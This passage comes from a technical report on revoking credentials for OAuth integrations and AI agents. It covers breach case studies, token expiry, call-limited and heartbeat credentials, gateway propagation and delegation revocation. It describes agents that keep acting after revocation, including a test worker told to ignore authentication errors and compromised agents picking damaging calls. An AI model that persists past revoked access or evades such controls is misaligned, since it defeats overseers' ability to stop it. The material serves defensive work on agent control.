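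Klue responded quickly, but the alert on 13 June didn't list the customers the thief had reached, so each customer had to search its own logs. Staff at Huntress received extortion emails on 16 June. Salesforce notified Insurity, an insurance-software company, the same day, according to Insurity's *Notification of Salesforce Klue security incident*. Klue also notified Autodesk that day, but Autodesk found that it didn't use Klue's Salesforce or Gong integration.

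### The Vercel breach

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, traced its April 2026 breach to an employee's use of Context.ai, a tool that let AI agents act in a user's other applications (Vercel, 2026). Vercel had no contract with the tool's vendor. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), the employee had signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions in Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's Google mail and files.

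Context AI discovered an intruder in its cloud servers in March. It shut the servers down and closed the product, but learned only in April that the intruder had probably copied users' OAuth tokens.

Shutting down a vendor's servers doesn't revoke its tokens. Google keeps the grant, and a thief who has the refresh token and any client secret that Google requires can get new access tokens from another computer. Context AI was closing the product anyway, so revoking every user's tokens in March wouldn't have broken anything it meant to keep running. Neither company says when the thief used the Vercel employee's token, so it isn't clear whether March would have been soon enough.

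The March response also shows that notifying people from a customer list can miss some who are affected. Context AI notified one customer it had identified as affected, but Vercel wasn't a customer. A list of the Google accounts behind the stored tokens would have included the Vercel employee's account.

By the time Vercel disclosed the breach, removing the Context.ai grant was no longer enough. The thief had taken over the employee's Google account, used it to enter their Vercel account, and then read some customers' environment variables. These are settings in which developers often keep API keys and database passwords. Each of these footholds needs its own revocation:

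| What the thief gained | How to end it |
|---|---|
| The Context.ai token | Remove the grant at Google |
| The employee's Google account | End its sessions and replace its login credentials |
| The employee's Vercel account | End its sessions and revoke any tokens created from it |
| Customers' API keys and passwords | Replace each one at the service that issued it |

Vercel warns customers that deleting their projects, or even their accounts, doesn't remove the danger described in the last row, because a stolen database password still works. It tells them to replace the secrets first. It also published the Context.ai application's ID so that administrators at other organizations could search their Google Workspace for grants to the same application.

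### Would shorter access tokens have helped?

Shorter-lived access tokens would have made little difference at Cloudflare if the thief had Drift's refresh token. Cloudflare recorded the thief's actions in its Salesforce system between 12 and 17 August, and its timeline shows seven visits, more than four hours apart. The longest lasted 4 minutes and 19 seconds. A thief who renewed at the start of each visit would have needed seven access tokens, whether each token lasted an hour or five minutes.

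At Klue, the thief took both access and refresh tokens. Datadog Security Labs found that the thief used refresh tokens in only some of the affected Salesforce systems. In the others, the stolen access tokens may have lasted long enough that the thief didn't need to renew them. Shorter-lived access tokens wouldn't have prevented the theft, but they might have made it easier to spot, because the thief would have had to renew them more often, and renewing leaves a login entry labelled "OAuth Refresh Token" that a customer can search for.

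The Gainsight tokens posed a different problem because they were between two and eight years old. Gainsight blames the breach on tokens that could stay valid until someone revoked or replaced them. If each had expired 90 days after issue, the newest would have stopped working in November 2023, almost two years before the thief tested them.

Gainsight now replaces its tokens every few hours and lets each refresh token work only once. This kind of rotation would have made a token copied in 2023 useless in 2025. Rotation would have protected Klue less, because the intruder added code to the live integration service to collect credentials, and that code could have copied each new token as it arrived.

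Gainsight also limits its tokens to trusted IP addresses. Salesforce noticed the Gainsight breach partly because the requests came from addresses that didn't belong to Gainsight, so a limit like this could have blocked the first of them. The limit works only if the thief uses an address that isn't on the trusted list. Klue says the activity Salesforce reported came from Klue's own integration service, whose address would have been on any such list.

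Short-lived access tokens are more useful once the platform has revoked the refresh tokens. Larsen and colleagues recommend setting session timeouts in Salesforce to limit how long a compromised session lasts. Even so, the attacker could have completed the whole Cloudflare export in five minutes.

### What a shared event could have carried

Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't learn until 23 August that its own data was involved. Under the Shared Signals Framework, Salesforce could have sent Cloudflare an event on 20 August that named Cloudflare as the tenant and Drift as the application. The thief's token no longer worked by then, but the event would have given Cloudflare three more days to look for credentials in the stolen support cases. Cloudflare replaced the 104 tokens between 26 and 29 August, at least nine days after the export.

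Salesforce and Cloudflare would have had to agree on what the event meant, because neither CAEP nor RISC defines an event for a stolen or revoked grant. There is also no standard field for the records a thief copied. Salesforce could have described them in the free-text explanation, which a person could read but software couldn't reliably act on.

Events sent from a vendor to the platforms could prevent more harm, because one platform may still accept stolen tokens after another has revoked its own. Klue could have sent the same warning to all nine services on 12 June, and each could then have suspended Klue's access without waiting for Klue to revoke the tokens.

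But a vendor can only report a theft it knows about. When Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens, it believed that customers who didn't use the Salesforce integration were unaffected. But on 9 August the thief had used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August, revoked those tokens and disabled the integration. Salesloft could have helped Google act eight days earlier by sending an event on 20 August, but only if it had covered every token in Drift's systems, including those that nobody yet knew were stolen. Context AI would have had to do the same in March.

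I think a vendor is right to revoke every customer's grants when an intruder may have reached its token database. A false alarm forces every customer to reconnect, which is unpleasant but much easier to repair than a stolen customer list.

### Tools for revoking in bulk

On 26 March 2026, GitHub (2026) added OAuth tokens and GitHub App tokens to an interface that revokes exposed credentials in bulk. It already covered personal access tokens, which developers create for their own scripts. It now takes five kinds:

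- classic personal access tokens
- fine-grained personal access tokens
- OAuth app tokens
- GitHub App tokens that act for a user
- GitHub App refresh tokens

Anyone can use the interface to revoke a token without logging in, even if the token belongs to someone else, whereas the standard revocation endpoint accepts a token only from the client that received it. A researcher who finds a file of stolen GitHub tokens can therefore revoke them without tracking down the vendor. Each request can contain up to 1,000 tokens, and GitHub allows 60 requests an hour, so one person could revoke 60,000 tokens an hour. If the 285 tokens in the Gainsight file had been GitHub tokens, they would have fitted in a single request.

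The danger of letting strangers revoke tokens is limited, since they need the token itself and could do more damage by using it. GitHub emails the owner and records the revocation in their security log. However, it can't reactivate a revoked token, so a mistaken revocation stops the owner's software from working until they create a new one. A customer who knows that a vendor has leaked its tokens also can't use the interface to revoke them without having copies.

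Buildkite, a service that builds and tests software, gives administrators a button to revoke their organisation's existing OAuth access and refresh tokens without contacting support (*Revoke OAuth access for your organization*). The revocation covers the administrator's own connections, including those of Buildkite's command-line program and its remote MCP server, through which AI agents use Buildkite. The affected integrations stop working until users authorise them again.

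Buildkite lists what the button leaves alone:

| Still works after the revocation | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Personal API access tokens | A script or thief with one of these is unaffected |
| Agent tokens | These belong to the programs that run build jobs, which are not AI agents |
| Browser sessions | A thief who is logged in stays logged in |
| OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token | Some OAuth access therefore survives |
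| Access to other organisations | Each organisation needs its own revocation |
| Authorisations made after the administrator confirms | Someone with a working session may be able to connect an application again |

The third and last rows are worst together. If a thief has both an OAuth token and a copied browser session, the button cancels the token, but the thief may be able to use the session to approve a new one. The administrator should therefore end the suspicious sessions first. The revocation also runs in the background, so tokens may still work after the administrator confirms it.

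An AI agent that connects to Buildkite with a personal API token would keep working, but one that connects through the remote MCP server with OAuth should stop. It is worth checking which kind of credential each agent uses before relying on the button in an emergency.

### Grants that nobody uses

Revoking an unused grant in advance is much easier, because no one has to reconnect anything. Material Security (2026) examined 22,332 applications with OAuth access across 21 companies' Google Workspace environments, or about 1,060 per environment. Of these, 10,545 (47.2%) had intact grants but no active use in the previous 90 days. It also found 1,064 applications with live tokens but no active users, for instance because the employee who approved them had left. Of those, 463 had permissions that Google classes as sensitive or restricted, such as full access to mail or files.

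These figures come from a press release for a product that finds and revokes such grants, and 21 environments are too few to represent companies in general. The figures also don't show how many of the grants a thief could use. Material Security counts 5,752 applications with no use in 180 days, but Google normally stops accepting a refresh token after six months without use, so some of those grants may have no working refresh token. Others may belong to an application that renews its tokens every day although nobody has opened it for months, and a thief who breaks into the application's vendor would find a working token.

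Material Security recommends starting with applications unused for 90 days and those with sensitive permissions but no current users. These criteria would also flag an application that runs once a year, such as a tax export, so it makes sense to ask the person who approved it before removing the grant. They would miss an assistant like Ana's, which works every night and looks active even after she has stopped reading what it does.

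## Comparing the methods on an agent that is still running

Suppose Ana's assistant goes wrong and starts moving meetings at 10 calls a second. At time zero the administrator revokes its access and blocks renewal. The number of meetings it can still move depends on how the Calendar API checks tokens. Each row of the table assumes the worst case, in which the assistant got its current token, or the API last checked that token, just before time zero.

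| Method | Most calls that still succeed | Running cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute JWT, expiry only | 36,000 | 1 renewal an hour | The API never learns of the revocation |
| 5-minute JWT, expiry only | 3,000 | 12 renewals an hour | An issuer outage of over five minutes stops every agent |
| Denylist, downloaded every 30 seconds | 300 | 120 downloads an hour for each API server | A disconnected server keeps using an old copy |
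| Introspection without a cache | Only calls already past the check | 36,000 lookups an hour | An issuer outage stops every call, or the API stops checking |
| Introspection with a 30-second cache | 300 | Up to 120 lookups an hour | The same, once the stored answer expires |
| Event, enforced in 2 seconds | 20 | One message for each revocation, plus upkeep of the stream | Delay or loss, as in the next two rows |
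| Event, enforced in 15 minutes | 9,000 | The same | The receiver acts late |
| Event lost, 28-hour token | 1,008,000 | The same | Probably nobody notices |
| Token good for 50 calls | 50 | 720 renewals an hour | A second token allows another 50 calls |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 400 | 360 short messages an hour | Lost heartbeats stop agents that did nothing wrong |

The figure for uncached introspection is slightly above zero. If a fifth of a second passes between the API's check and the change to the calendar, two calls will have passed the check by time zero and will probably finish. If the issuer takes seven seconds to copy the decision to all its servers, up to 70 more could succeed.

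Events give both the second-lowest number in the table and the highest, so they need a fallback. Suppose that the API enforces a share *p* of events in two seconds and never receives the rest. If a fresh token allows *F* calls before it expires, the average number of late calls is

20*p* + *F*(1 − *p*)

The event stream allows fewer calls than the 300 allowed by a 30-second cache only if *p* is above 99.97% with 28-hour tokens, 99.2% with 60-minute tokens or 90.6% with 5-minute tokens. An unreliable event stream is therefore much less dangerous with 5-minute tokens. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest the same token lifetime for agents and consider it workable if transactions finish quickly.

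### Tokens limited by number of calls

An agent's speed affects every row in the table except the 50-call token's. At 100 calls a second, a 30-second cache would let through 3,000 calls, while the token would still allow 50. South proposes this kind of limit in the OpenID Foundation's white paper because expiry alone is "ill-suited for high-velocity agents" and nobody can guarantee prompt revocation everywhere. The white paper doesn't specify a token format or who should keep the count.

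The issuer grants a token for, say, 50 calls, and the API subtracts one each time it serves a request. After the last call, the client has to ask the issuer for another token, and the issuer refuses if the administrator has revoked access. A client that has used *k* of its *n* calls at time zero can make at most *n* − *k* more, or about 25 on average here.

At a steady 10 calls a second, the 50-call token is no better than a time limit. It lasts five seconds, so a five-second introspection cache would allow about as many late calls and need about as many requests to the issuer. The methods differ when the agent changes speed. At 100 calls a second, the cache allows 500 late calls and the token still allows 50, but the issuer has to handle 7,200 renewals an hour. At one call a minute, the token lasts 50 minutes.

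It is therefore better to combine the two limits. For an agent making *v* calls a second with a token that expires after *T* seconds or *n* calls, the number of late calls is at most

min(*n*, *vT*)

*SAGA* (2025), a design for communication between agents, sets both limits. When either is reached, the agent needs a new one-time key from a central provider. The provider hands out one key at a time because a compromised agent could use any spare keys, even though this means more requests.

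*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) sets both limits for individual tools. Its example policy for a bank gives the "send_money" tool one call and 30 seconds. A gateway in front of the tools keeps the count, and each check takes less than 0.2 milliseconds.

Calls have to be counted in one place. If 20 API servers validate a signed 50-call token and each keeps its own count, the agent can make 1,000 calls. A shared counter fixes this, but the servers then have to contact it on every call, which gives up much of the benefit of checking tokens locally. Suresh and Gao's gateway also checks for revocation on every call, so the count is mainly useful there when a revocation hasn't reached the gateway.

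### Tokens kept alive by a heartbeat

A heartbeat credential stops working unless somebody keeps renewing proof that the agent may continue. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, designed one for agents that start other agents. Suppose that the assistant consists of a parent program and several workers that call the API:

1. Every 10 seconds the parent signs a short message, the heartbeat, that identifies the current 10-second period.
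2. A worker adds the latest heartbeat to each request for access. It also signs a random challenge from the API with its own key, so a copied heartbeat is useless without that key.
3. The API checks both signatures with public keys and uses its own clock to confirm that the heartbeat is no more than three periods old.
4. To stop the workers, the operator stops the parent. The last heartbeat soon becomes too old, and the API refuses every worker.

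No revocation message has to reach the API or the workers. If *W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δ the interval between heartbeats and *ε* the largest difference between the clocks, access ends within

*W* + Δ + *ε*

With Deochake's recommended settings, this is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds plus any clock error. At 10 calls a second, that allows 400 late calls.

Deochake tested the design with five workers that used a language model to choose their calls. After the parent stopped, workers with one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the measurement ended. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 by the end of the hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In another test, Deochake told a worker to ignore authentication errors. The worker kept trying, but the API refused all 10 attempts.

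The claimed 90-fold improvement over OAuth compares the heartbeat's 40 seconds with a one-hour token. Against a 5-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold, and introspection with a 30-second cache cuts off access slightly faster than the heartbeat. The heartbeat's main advantage is that the API can enforce it without contacting the issuer. Deochake says that introspection fails open when the issuer is unreachable, but the introspection standard leaves that choice to the API.

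Heartbeats add little overhead. Each is 168 bytes, and creating, using and checking one takes 0.26 milliseconds in Deochake's faster implementation. However, the API has to support the scheme, and it can't distinguish a fault in delivering heartbeats from a revocation, so all the workers stop after 40 seconds without a heartbeat, including those in the middle of useful work. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, the API wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. The parent can reduce this by sending heartbeats in advance, but three extra ones would also give a revoked worker up to 30 more seconds of access.

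An API whose clock runs 30 seconds slow may accept a worker for 70 seconds, or 700 calls. A thief with the parent's signing key can keep making new heartbeats indefinitely, even after the parent is stopped. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts the time limit only on the assumption that clocks and keys are reliable. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that short-lived and heartbeat credentials can leave gaps in revocation if a worker has used its token to create another token or to start a job that no longer checks the original.

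The administrator also needs control over whatever sends the heartbeats. If the assistant's vendor runs the parent, Ana's employer has to ask the vendor to stop it. A misbehaving parent will keep its workers running until somebody shuts it down, so the signing key is safer in a separate program that the agent can't control.

Like any revocation delay, Deochake's 40 seconds excludes the time it takes to notice a problem. Suresh and Gao try to shorten that time with an automatic trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each suspicious event. By default, the agent loses write access after the second event and all access after the third. This still depends on the system recognising suspicious behaviour.

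### Parakhin's simulation

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) uses a simulation to compare four ways of limiting a revoked agent. The simulation measures time in ticks, which could be any length. In the main scenario, an agent that synchronises customer records makes 100 calls a tick, and the issuer revokes its access at tick 0.

| Strategy | Parakhin's bound on late calls | Values used | Result |
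|---|---|---|---|
| Eager: the issuer sends the revocation to every agent | Speed × network delay | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Lease: the token expires | Speed × lifetime | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Lazy: the agent checks with the issuer at intervals | Speed × (network delay + interval) | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Call limit | The number of calls allowed | 50 | 50 |

Parakhin ran each strategy 10 times, and each strategy's result stayed the same because nothing in this scenario is random. The results largely follow from the assumed bounds, so they confirm that the program multiplies correctly but provide little evidence about real services. The 120-fold advantage of call limits over expiry is 6,000 divided by 50, and both numbers come from the chosen settings. With a limit of 500 calls, the call-limited token would have tied with eager revocation.

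The match for the lazy strategy is also less exact than it appears, because the prediction in the table uses a network delay of one tick. The scenario's delay is five ticks, which would make the bound 2,800.

In the other two scenarios, call limits don't always allow the fewest late calls. The banking scenario has 10 slower agents that pass authority to one another. Eager revocation allowed 14.9 late calls on average, expiry 29.9, the call limit 32.3 and lazy checks 35.3. The timing favored expiry somewhat, because the revocation came when the 120-tick token had only 20 ticks left. Even so, the result shows that a slow agent can take a long time to use up its calls.

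In the third scenario, a monitor detects a burst of activity and revokes access automatically. The call limit allowed 16 late calls, while expiry allowed 2,951, about 184 times as many. But expiry could not stop any calls in this simulation, because the tokens last 3,000 ticks and the simulation ends after 300. Lazy checks did slightly better than the call limit, with 10.8 late calls.

Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about 10 calls a second shouldn't hold tokens limited only by time. The simulation doesn't establish that threshold, since a short enough lifetime or cache gives the same bound at any known call rate. Parakhin also assigns expiring tokens to bulk synchronisation of customer records, although expiry allowed 6,000 late calls for that job in the main scenario.

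Parakhin works at Okta, which could benefit from demand for new controls on agents. The code is public, so others can change the settings and see how much the ranking depends on them. They should probably also have the API or a gateway count the calls instead of the agent. The simulated agent asks the issuer for permission when its calls run out, but a compromised agent might keep calling, so in practice the API or gateway has to enforce the limit.

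### What a call limit leaves out

The bound of *n* calls applies to each credential. An assistant with separate 50-call tokens for calendar, mail and files could make 150 late calls, and 10 workers with three such tokens each could make 1,500. Suresh and Gao don't let an agent pass on a larger limit than its own. But that rule compares each worker only with its parent, so it doesn't by itself limit the workers' combined total.

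*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that may buy one item and delegates the job to two others. If each of them may also buy one item, they can buy two in total. The remedy is a shared record in which each agent reserves part of the limit before it acts. If the limit is one item, the second agent's reservation fails even if the first purchase is still in progress.

Calls also differ greatly in their effects. Parakhin acknowledges that the limit restricts how many operations an agent performs, not their effect, and that a compromised agent could choose the most damaging ones. If every call does the same harm, reducing the limit from 36,000 calls to 50 reduces the maximum harm 720-fold. If one call can delete the whole calendar, lowering the limit even to one call doesn't reduce the maximum harm.

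A limit on money, records or recipients can therefore be more useful than one on calls. Suresh and Gao's example policy allows one payment and checks where the recipient's details came from, but it sets no maximum amount. In one of their tests, a token limited only by lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before it ran out, because neither limit depended on whether a call was legitimate or prompted by an attacker. The full system blocked all three malicious calls and completed the user's task.

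### Choosing a method for each kind of action

**Reading.** If a store holds *R* records and each call returns *r* of them, an agent making *v* calls a second copies everything in *R*/(*rv*) seconds. At ten calls a second and 250 appointments a call, an assistant would copy a calendar of 5,000 appointments in two seconds. Of the methods in the table, only a check on every call would reliably protect much of the calendar, and nobody can take back what the assistant has already read. The employer therefore has to restrict beforehand what the assistant can read.

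A customer database with 10 million records would take 40,000 calls, or about 67 minutes, so the revocation delay matters much more:

| Method | Records still exposed after revocation | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 9,000,000 | 90% |
| 5-minute token | 750,000 | 7.5% |
| 30-second cache | 75,000 | 0.75% |
| 50-call token | 12,500 | 0.125% |

A 30-second cache seems reasonable for ordinary business records. For confidential ones, a limit on the number of records is better, since an agent could get around a limit on calls by asking for larger pages.

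The acceptable delay depends on how many changes somebody can undo. If that number is *K* and the agent makes *v* calls a second, access has to end within *K*/*v* seconds. Suppose Ana's colleagues could put back 100 meetings by hand. At 10 calls a second, the assistant has to stop within 10 seconds, so the employer needs a 10-second cache, a 100-call token, or a prompt event with one of these as a fallback. If the API records every old meeting time and a script can restore them, even the 3,000 changes possible with a 5-minute token may be tolerable.

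Some changes are only partly reversible. Moving a meeting may send an email to everyone invited, and restoring the old time doesn't unsend it. The administrator should calculate *K* from the hardest effect to repair, or turn off notifications for changes the assistant makes.

If a single irreversible action, such as a payment or deletion, can do all the harm, no calls after revocation are acceptable. A short token lifetime, a cache and a 50-call limit all allow at least one. The API therefore needs to check for revocation immediately before each of these actions and refuse the call if the issuer doesn't answer.

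*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a token that permits one exact action and stops working if the relevant conditions have changed since approval. An agent approved to pay one invoice couldn't use that token to pay another. If the conditions included the supplier's bank details, the token would fail if somebody changed them. The service still has to check for revocation when the agent uses the token, because the issuer might have created it a second before time zero.

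For high-risk actions, South recommends a form of OAuth in which the agent sends an approval request to the user's phone and keeps working while it waits. This suits an assistant that runs overnight, although people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. For bank transfers, South also recommends stricter security rules that tie a token to a cryptographic key. This protects against a thief who copies the token, but not against a misbehaving agent that holds the key.

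The API can make a fresh lookup for each call that sends a payment or deletes something, and use a cache for the rest. If the assistant makes 600 calls a minute and one in 100 does either of these, the API needs six lookups a minute for those calls and two for a 30-second cache. Checking every call would take 600.

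## Checking that a revocation reached every tool gateway

An AI agent often reaches its tools through gateways, servers that receive its tool calls and can refuse them. Suppose Ana's assistant now also edits files and updates a database. It works through eight gateways, and each keeps its own copy of the assistant's permission. When the administrator revokes that permission, the issuer's console shows "revoked", but this status covers only the issuer's records. Any gateway that hasn't received the revocation still accepts the assistant's calls.

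### Six stages of a revocation

Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages, C0 to C5. They assume that the issuer sends events to receivers, each of which then updates its assigned gateways.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0, committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation | No other system knows about it |
| C1, queued | The transmitter has saved a signed event to send | The event doesn't arrive |
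| C2, acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed that the event arrived | The receiver loses it |
| C3, stored | The receiver has verified and saved the event | The receiver can't pass it on |
| C4, enforced | Every gateway has saved an instruction to refuse the assistant, and has confirmed this | A call that passed the check earlier may still finish |
| C5, effects prevented | The assistant has changed nothing through any of the gateways during an agreed period | The assistant may use a gateway that isn't on the list, or act after the period ends |

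An effect is a lasting change, such as a written file or a new database row.

Records of the first four stages can't show whether the last two happened. Two revocations could be identical up to C3. In the first, the receiver then updates all its gateways and they refuse the assistant. In the second, the connection to one gateway is down, and the assistant writes a file through it. Someone who has only the records up to C3 can't tell that the first revocation was completed and the second wasn't.

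The gateways can get around this by refusing calls once their copy of the permission passes a maximum age, just as an API can refuse calls when its denylist is too old. Alternatively, the administrator can collect evidence from the gateways and data stores.

Liu and colleagues wrote a monitoring program that collects this evidence and tested it on eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. The monitor made no mistakes. A rule that treated C3 as completion wrongly passed all seven incomplete revocations, and a rule that treated C4 as completion wrongly passed five of them, for instance because an effect had already occurred or nobody had checked for one. The researchers designed the cases to expose such errors, so the counts aren't error rates for real systems.

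### An acknowledged event that four gateways never received

The main experiment reproduced the second revocation on 16 cloud servers. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, ended a session and pushed a CAEP session-revoked event to two receivers, A and B. Each receiver handled four of the eight gateways, which controlled access to a file store and a database.

The researchers then added a network rule on receiver B that stopped B from sending updates to its gateways. B could still receive events from Keycloak, and tool calls could still reach the gateways.

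In each round, a test program sent 225 calls, 113 to A's gateways and 112 to B's. Each call would write one file or one database row if a gateway let it through.

| Condition | Receiver B's record | Confirmations from B's gateways | Calls that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Acknowledged and stored | 4 | 0 of 225 |
| B cut off from its gateways | Acknowledged and stored | 0 | 112 of 225 |
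| Connection restored | Acknowledged and stored | 4 | 0 of 225 |

These results were the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of 16 servers. The figures are counts of effects in the file store and the database, so they don't depend on the gateways' own reports.

The experiment shows that Keycloak's delivery record can be accurate while half the gateways still accept the agent. The researchers planted the fault and decided in advance how many calls would go through B's gateways, so the share of calls that succeeded, 49.78%, doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. If B had handled only one gateway, about 28 calls would have succeeded.

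After B acknowledged the event, Keycloak counted it as delivered and stopped holding it for collection, so neither waiting nor switching B from push to poll delivery would have fixed the fault. Liu and colleagues conclude that a missing confirmation from a gateway has to trigger the repair, unless the gateways can get revocations from another source.

They also simulated 1,000 gateways with a fault that blocked 20% of direct deliveries. When gateways could also get missed revocations from one another or from a shared log, each accepted 0.9 late calls on average, compared with 50.5 when they only polled the log. With 50% of deliveries blocked, gateways with both fallbacks accepted only 1.7 late calls but needed 9.5 messages each. The researchers count this as a failure because they had set a limit of 8.1 in advance. For an agent that can delete files, the extra messages would probably be worth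 it.

### What live agents did after revocation

Liu and colleagues tested a live agent on ten tasks from MCPMark, a set of tests for agents that use outside tools, because a fixed list of calls can't show how an agent responds to a refusal. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and chose each call after seeing the result of the last one.

After the agent's first tool call finished, the test software logged out the Keycloak session and waited for both receivers to verify the event. It then passed the result back to the agent, which continued its task.

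| | Gateways enforced the revocation | Gateways didn't get the update |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Effects | 0 | 145 (66 in files, 79 in the database) |

The difference between 31 and 344 partly reflects how the agent behaved. After a refusal it soon gave up, making about two attempts per run in the runs that made later calls. When its calls worked, it made about 19. The agent never attempted most of the 313 calls that make up the difference, so 313 is not the number of calls that enforcement blocked.

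The agent also completed its task in only 4 of the 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation. A more capable model might have made more changes or looked for another route after a refusal, but a test of one small model on ten tasks can't show whether it would. The result does show that an agent can keep making changes after every receiver has stored the revocation.

### Sub-agents with narrower tokens

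The list of gateways gets longer when an agent delegates work. Suppose Ana's assistant asks a sub-agent to book meeting rooms and gives it a token that works only for rooms. South describes two ways to create that token.

With OAuth Token Exchange, the assistant asks the issuer for a narrower token. The issuer can then record which sub-agent got it and revoke it later, but every delegation needs a request to the issuer.

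The alternative is a token that its holder can narrow offline. One such format is the Macaroon. To create one, the issuer runs an identifier and a secret key *K* through a keyed hash, a function that produces a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse:

s₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

The assistant adds a restriction by using this code as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "rooms only")

The delegating agent gives the sub-agent the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but keeps s₀. The sub-agent can add more restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove "rooms only" without s₀. An API that knows *K* repeats the calculation to check the token. The issuer takes no part in the delegation and may not know about it.

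*CAPMAS* (2026), a design for delegation between agents, uses Macaroons this way. Its main agent restricts a copy of its token to a projects service before giving that copy to the agent that manages projects. The main agent keeps the broader original and later makes a different copy from it for a human-resources agent.

South's white paper calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved", because there is no clear and immediate way to pass the user's decision down a chain of offline tokens. The main difficulty is notifying the right APIs. Every narrowed Macaroon still contains the original identifier, so an API that refuses this identifier also refuses all the copies. But the issuer doesn't know which sub-agents hold copies or where they will use them, so it may not know which APIs to notify. It also can't cut off one sub-agent without cutting off the others unless each copy has its own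 identifier.

South expects shared security events and OpenID Provider Commands to help. OpenID Provider Commands is a protocol that lets an identity provider order a service to "Unauthorize" a user's account. The events and commands still have to reach the right services, and each service has to enforce the decision at its gateways.

Other designs check for revocations when the sub-agent uses its token. *AgentCap* checks every link from that token back to the original, without reusing earlier results. Subramanian and Sengupta note that such a check takes longer for longer chains. If each lookup takes 20 milliseconds and the gateway makes them one after another, a chain of five tokens adds 100 milliseconds to every call.

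Another suggestion is a cryptographic accumulator, a published value that represents all the valid tokens. Each token carries a proof that it belongs to the set, and once the issuer removes the token, its proof fails against the new value. This replaces the separate lookups, but the cryptography is complex, and a gateway that still has the old value can accept a revoked token.

### Cutting off work that another user authorised

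The simplest way to stop sub-agents is to revoke everything below the agent whose access has ended. In *xChk* (2026), an identity system for agents, deleting a parent agent also revokes its descendants and their API keys. This works well if every agent has only one parent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that delegations between agents can also branch and merge.

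Suppose Ana's assistant and her colleague Ben's assistant use the same room-booking agent, which passes work to a notification agent at another company. If Ana withdraws her delegation and the system revokes everything below it, Ben can't book rooms either. If Ben's assistant had never used the room-booking agent, that agent and the notification agent should both lose their access, but a system that revokes only within Ana's company would miss the notification agent.

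Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose access. If *G* is the network of delegations and *e* is the one that Ana withdraws, then

agents to cut off = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that still have a chain of valid delegations from an authorised starting point. The room-booking agent still has such a chain through Ben, so it keeps its access.

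The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one parent. They then withdrew delegations one at a time, 1,960 in all, and compared different rules:

| Rule | Withdrawals where it cut off exactly the right agents |
|---|---|
| Revoke everything below the withdrawn delegation | 35.7% |
| Do the same, but only within one organisation | 49.0% |
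| Revoke only agents with no other valid chain | 100% |

In 320 cases, the agent had another valid parent. The third rule preserved the agent in all 320, and the first rule preserved it in none. Both results follow from how the rules are defined, so they confirm that the software works but don't show how often real systems share agents. The researchers also chose the workflows themselves.

A program handling several withdrawals at once has to remove all the withdrawn delegations before working out which agents keep their access. If Ana and Ben both withdraw, the room-booking agent should lose its access, but a program that checks each withdrawal separately finds the other delegation still valid each time and revokes nothing. In tests on random networks, checking withdrawals separately and combining the results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches.

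VERA's rule assumes that any one valid delegation is enough, so it would give the wrong answer for a payment agent that needs approval from two managers. VERA also does not cover how revocations reach the gateways, so an agent could be correctly listed as revoked and still keep working.

Once Ana withdraws her permission, the shared agent has to stop using it, even if the agent keeps running for Ben. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes switching the agent's continuing work to Ben's permission in a single step, and only if Ben's permission is sufficient on its own.

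If the shared agent itself may be compromised, the administrator should cut it off for everyone. In less certain cases, a temporary restriction may be enough. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it can currently use. A gateway could therefore stop the room-booking agent from making changes during an investigation without revoking its delegations.

### A revocation drill

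Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a revocation as complete name the gateways, include a confirmation from each, and specify the calls, the period and the records of effects that the report covers. An administrator can gather much of this evidence by using a test agent that makes harmless changes.

1. List every gateway the agent can use and the system that sends it revocations. Compare the list with the data stores' access logs, which may reveal a forgotten gateway or a direct connection.
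2. Give the test agent its own grant, and have it delegate to a sub-agent. Let a second test agent, whose access you won't revoke, use the same sub-agent.
3. Have the first agent and its sub-agent write a numbered line through each gateway every second, including the sender's name, the gateway's name and the time. Make sure that every gateway accepts some calls before you go on, or a later refusal may have another cause.
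4. Set a deadline, such as 60 seconds. Revoke the first agent's access with the procedure you would use in an emergency, and record the time.
5. Collect a refusal from each gateway. A timeout doesn't count, because a gateway that is down may accept the token when it returns.
6. Search the data stores themselves for lines sent after the deadline. Keep the calls going until the agent's last access token would have expired, and search again the next day.
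7. Check that the sub-agent has stopped working for the first agent and still works for the second.

If a gateway runs on several servers, it is best to call each one directly. Through a load balancer that picks one of 20 servers at random, it takes about 150 calls to be 99% sure of reaching them all.

The monitor's four verdicts also suit the drill:

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Every gateway refused by the deadline, and the stores contain no late changes | Complete for these gateways and this period |
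| Some gateways haven't refused or confirmed the revocation | Partly enforced |
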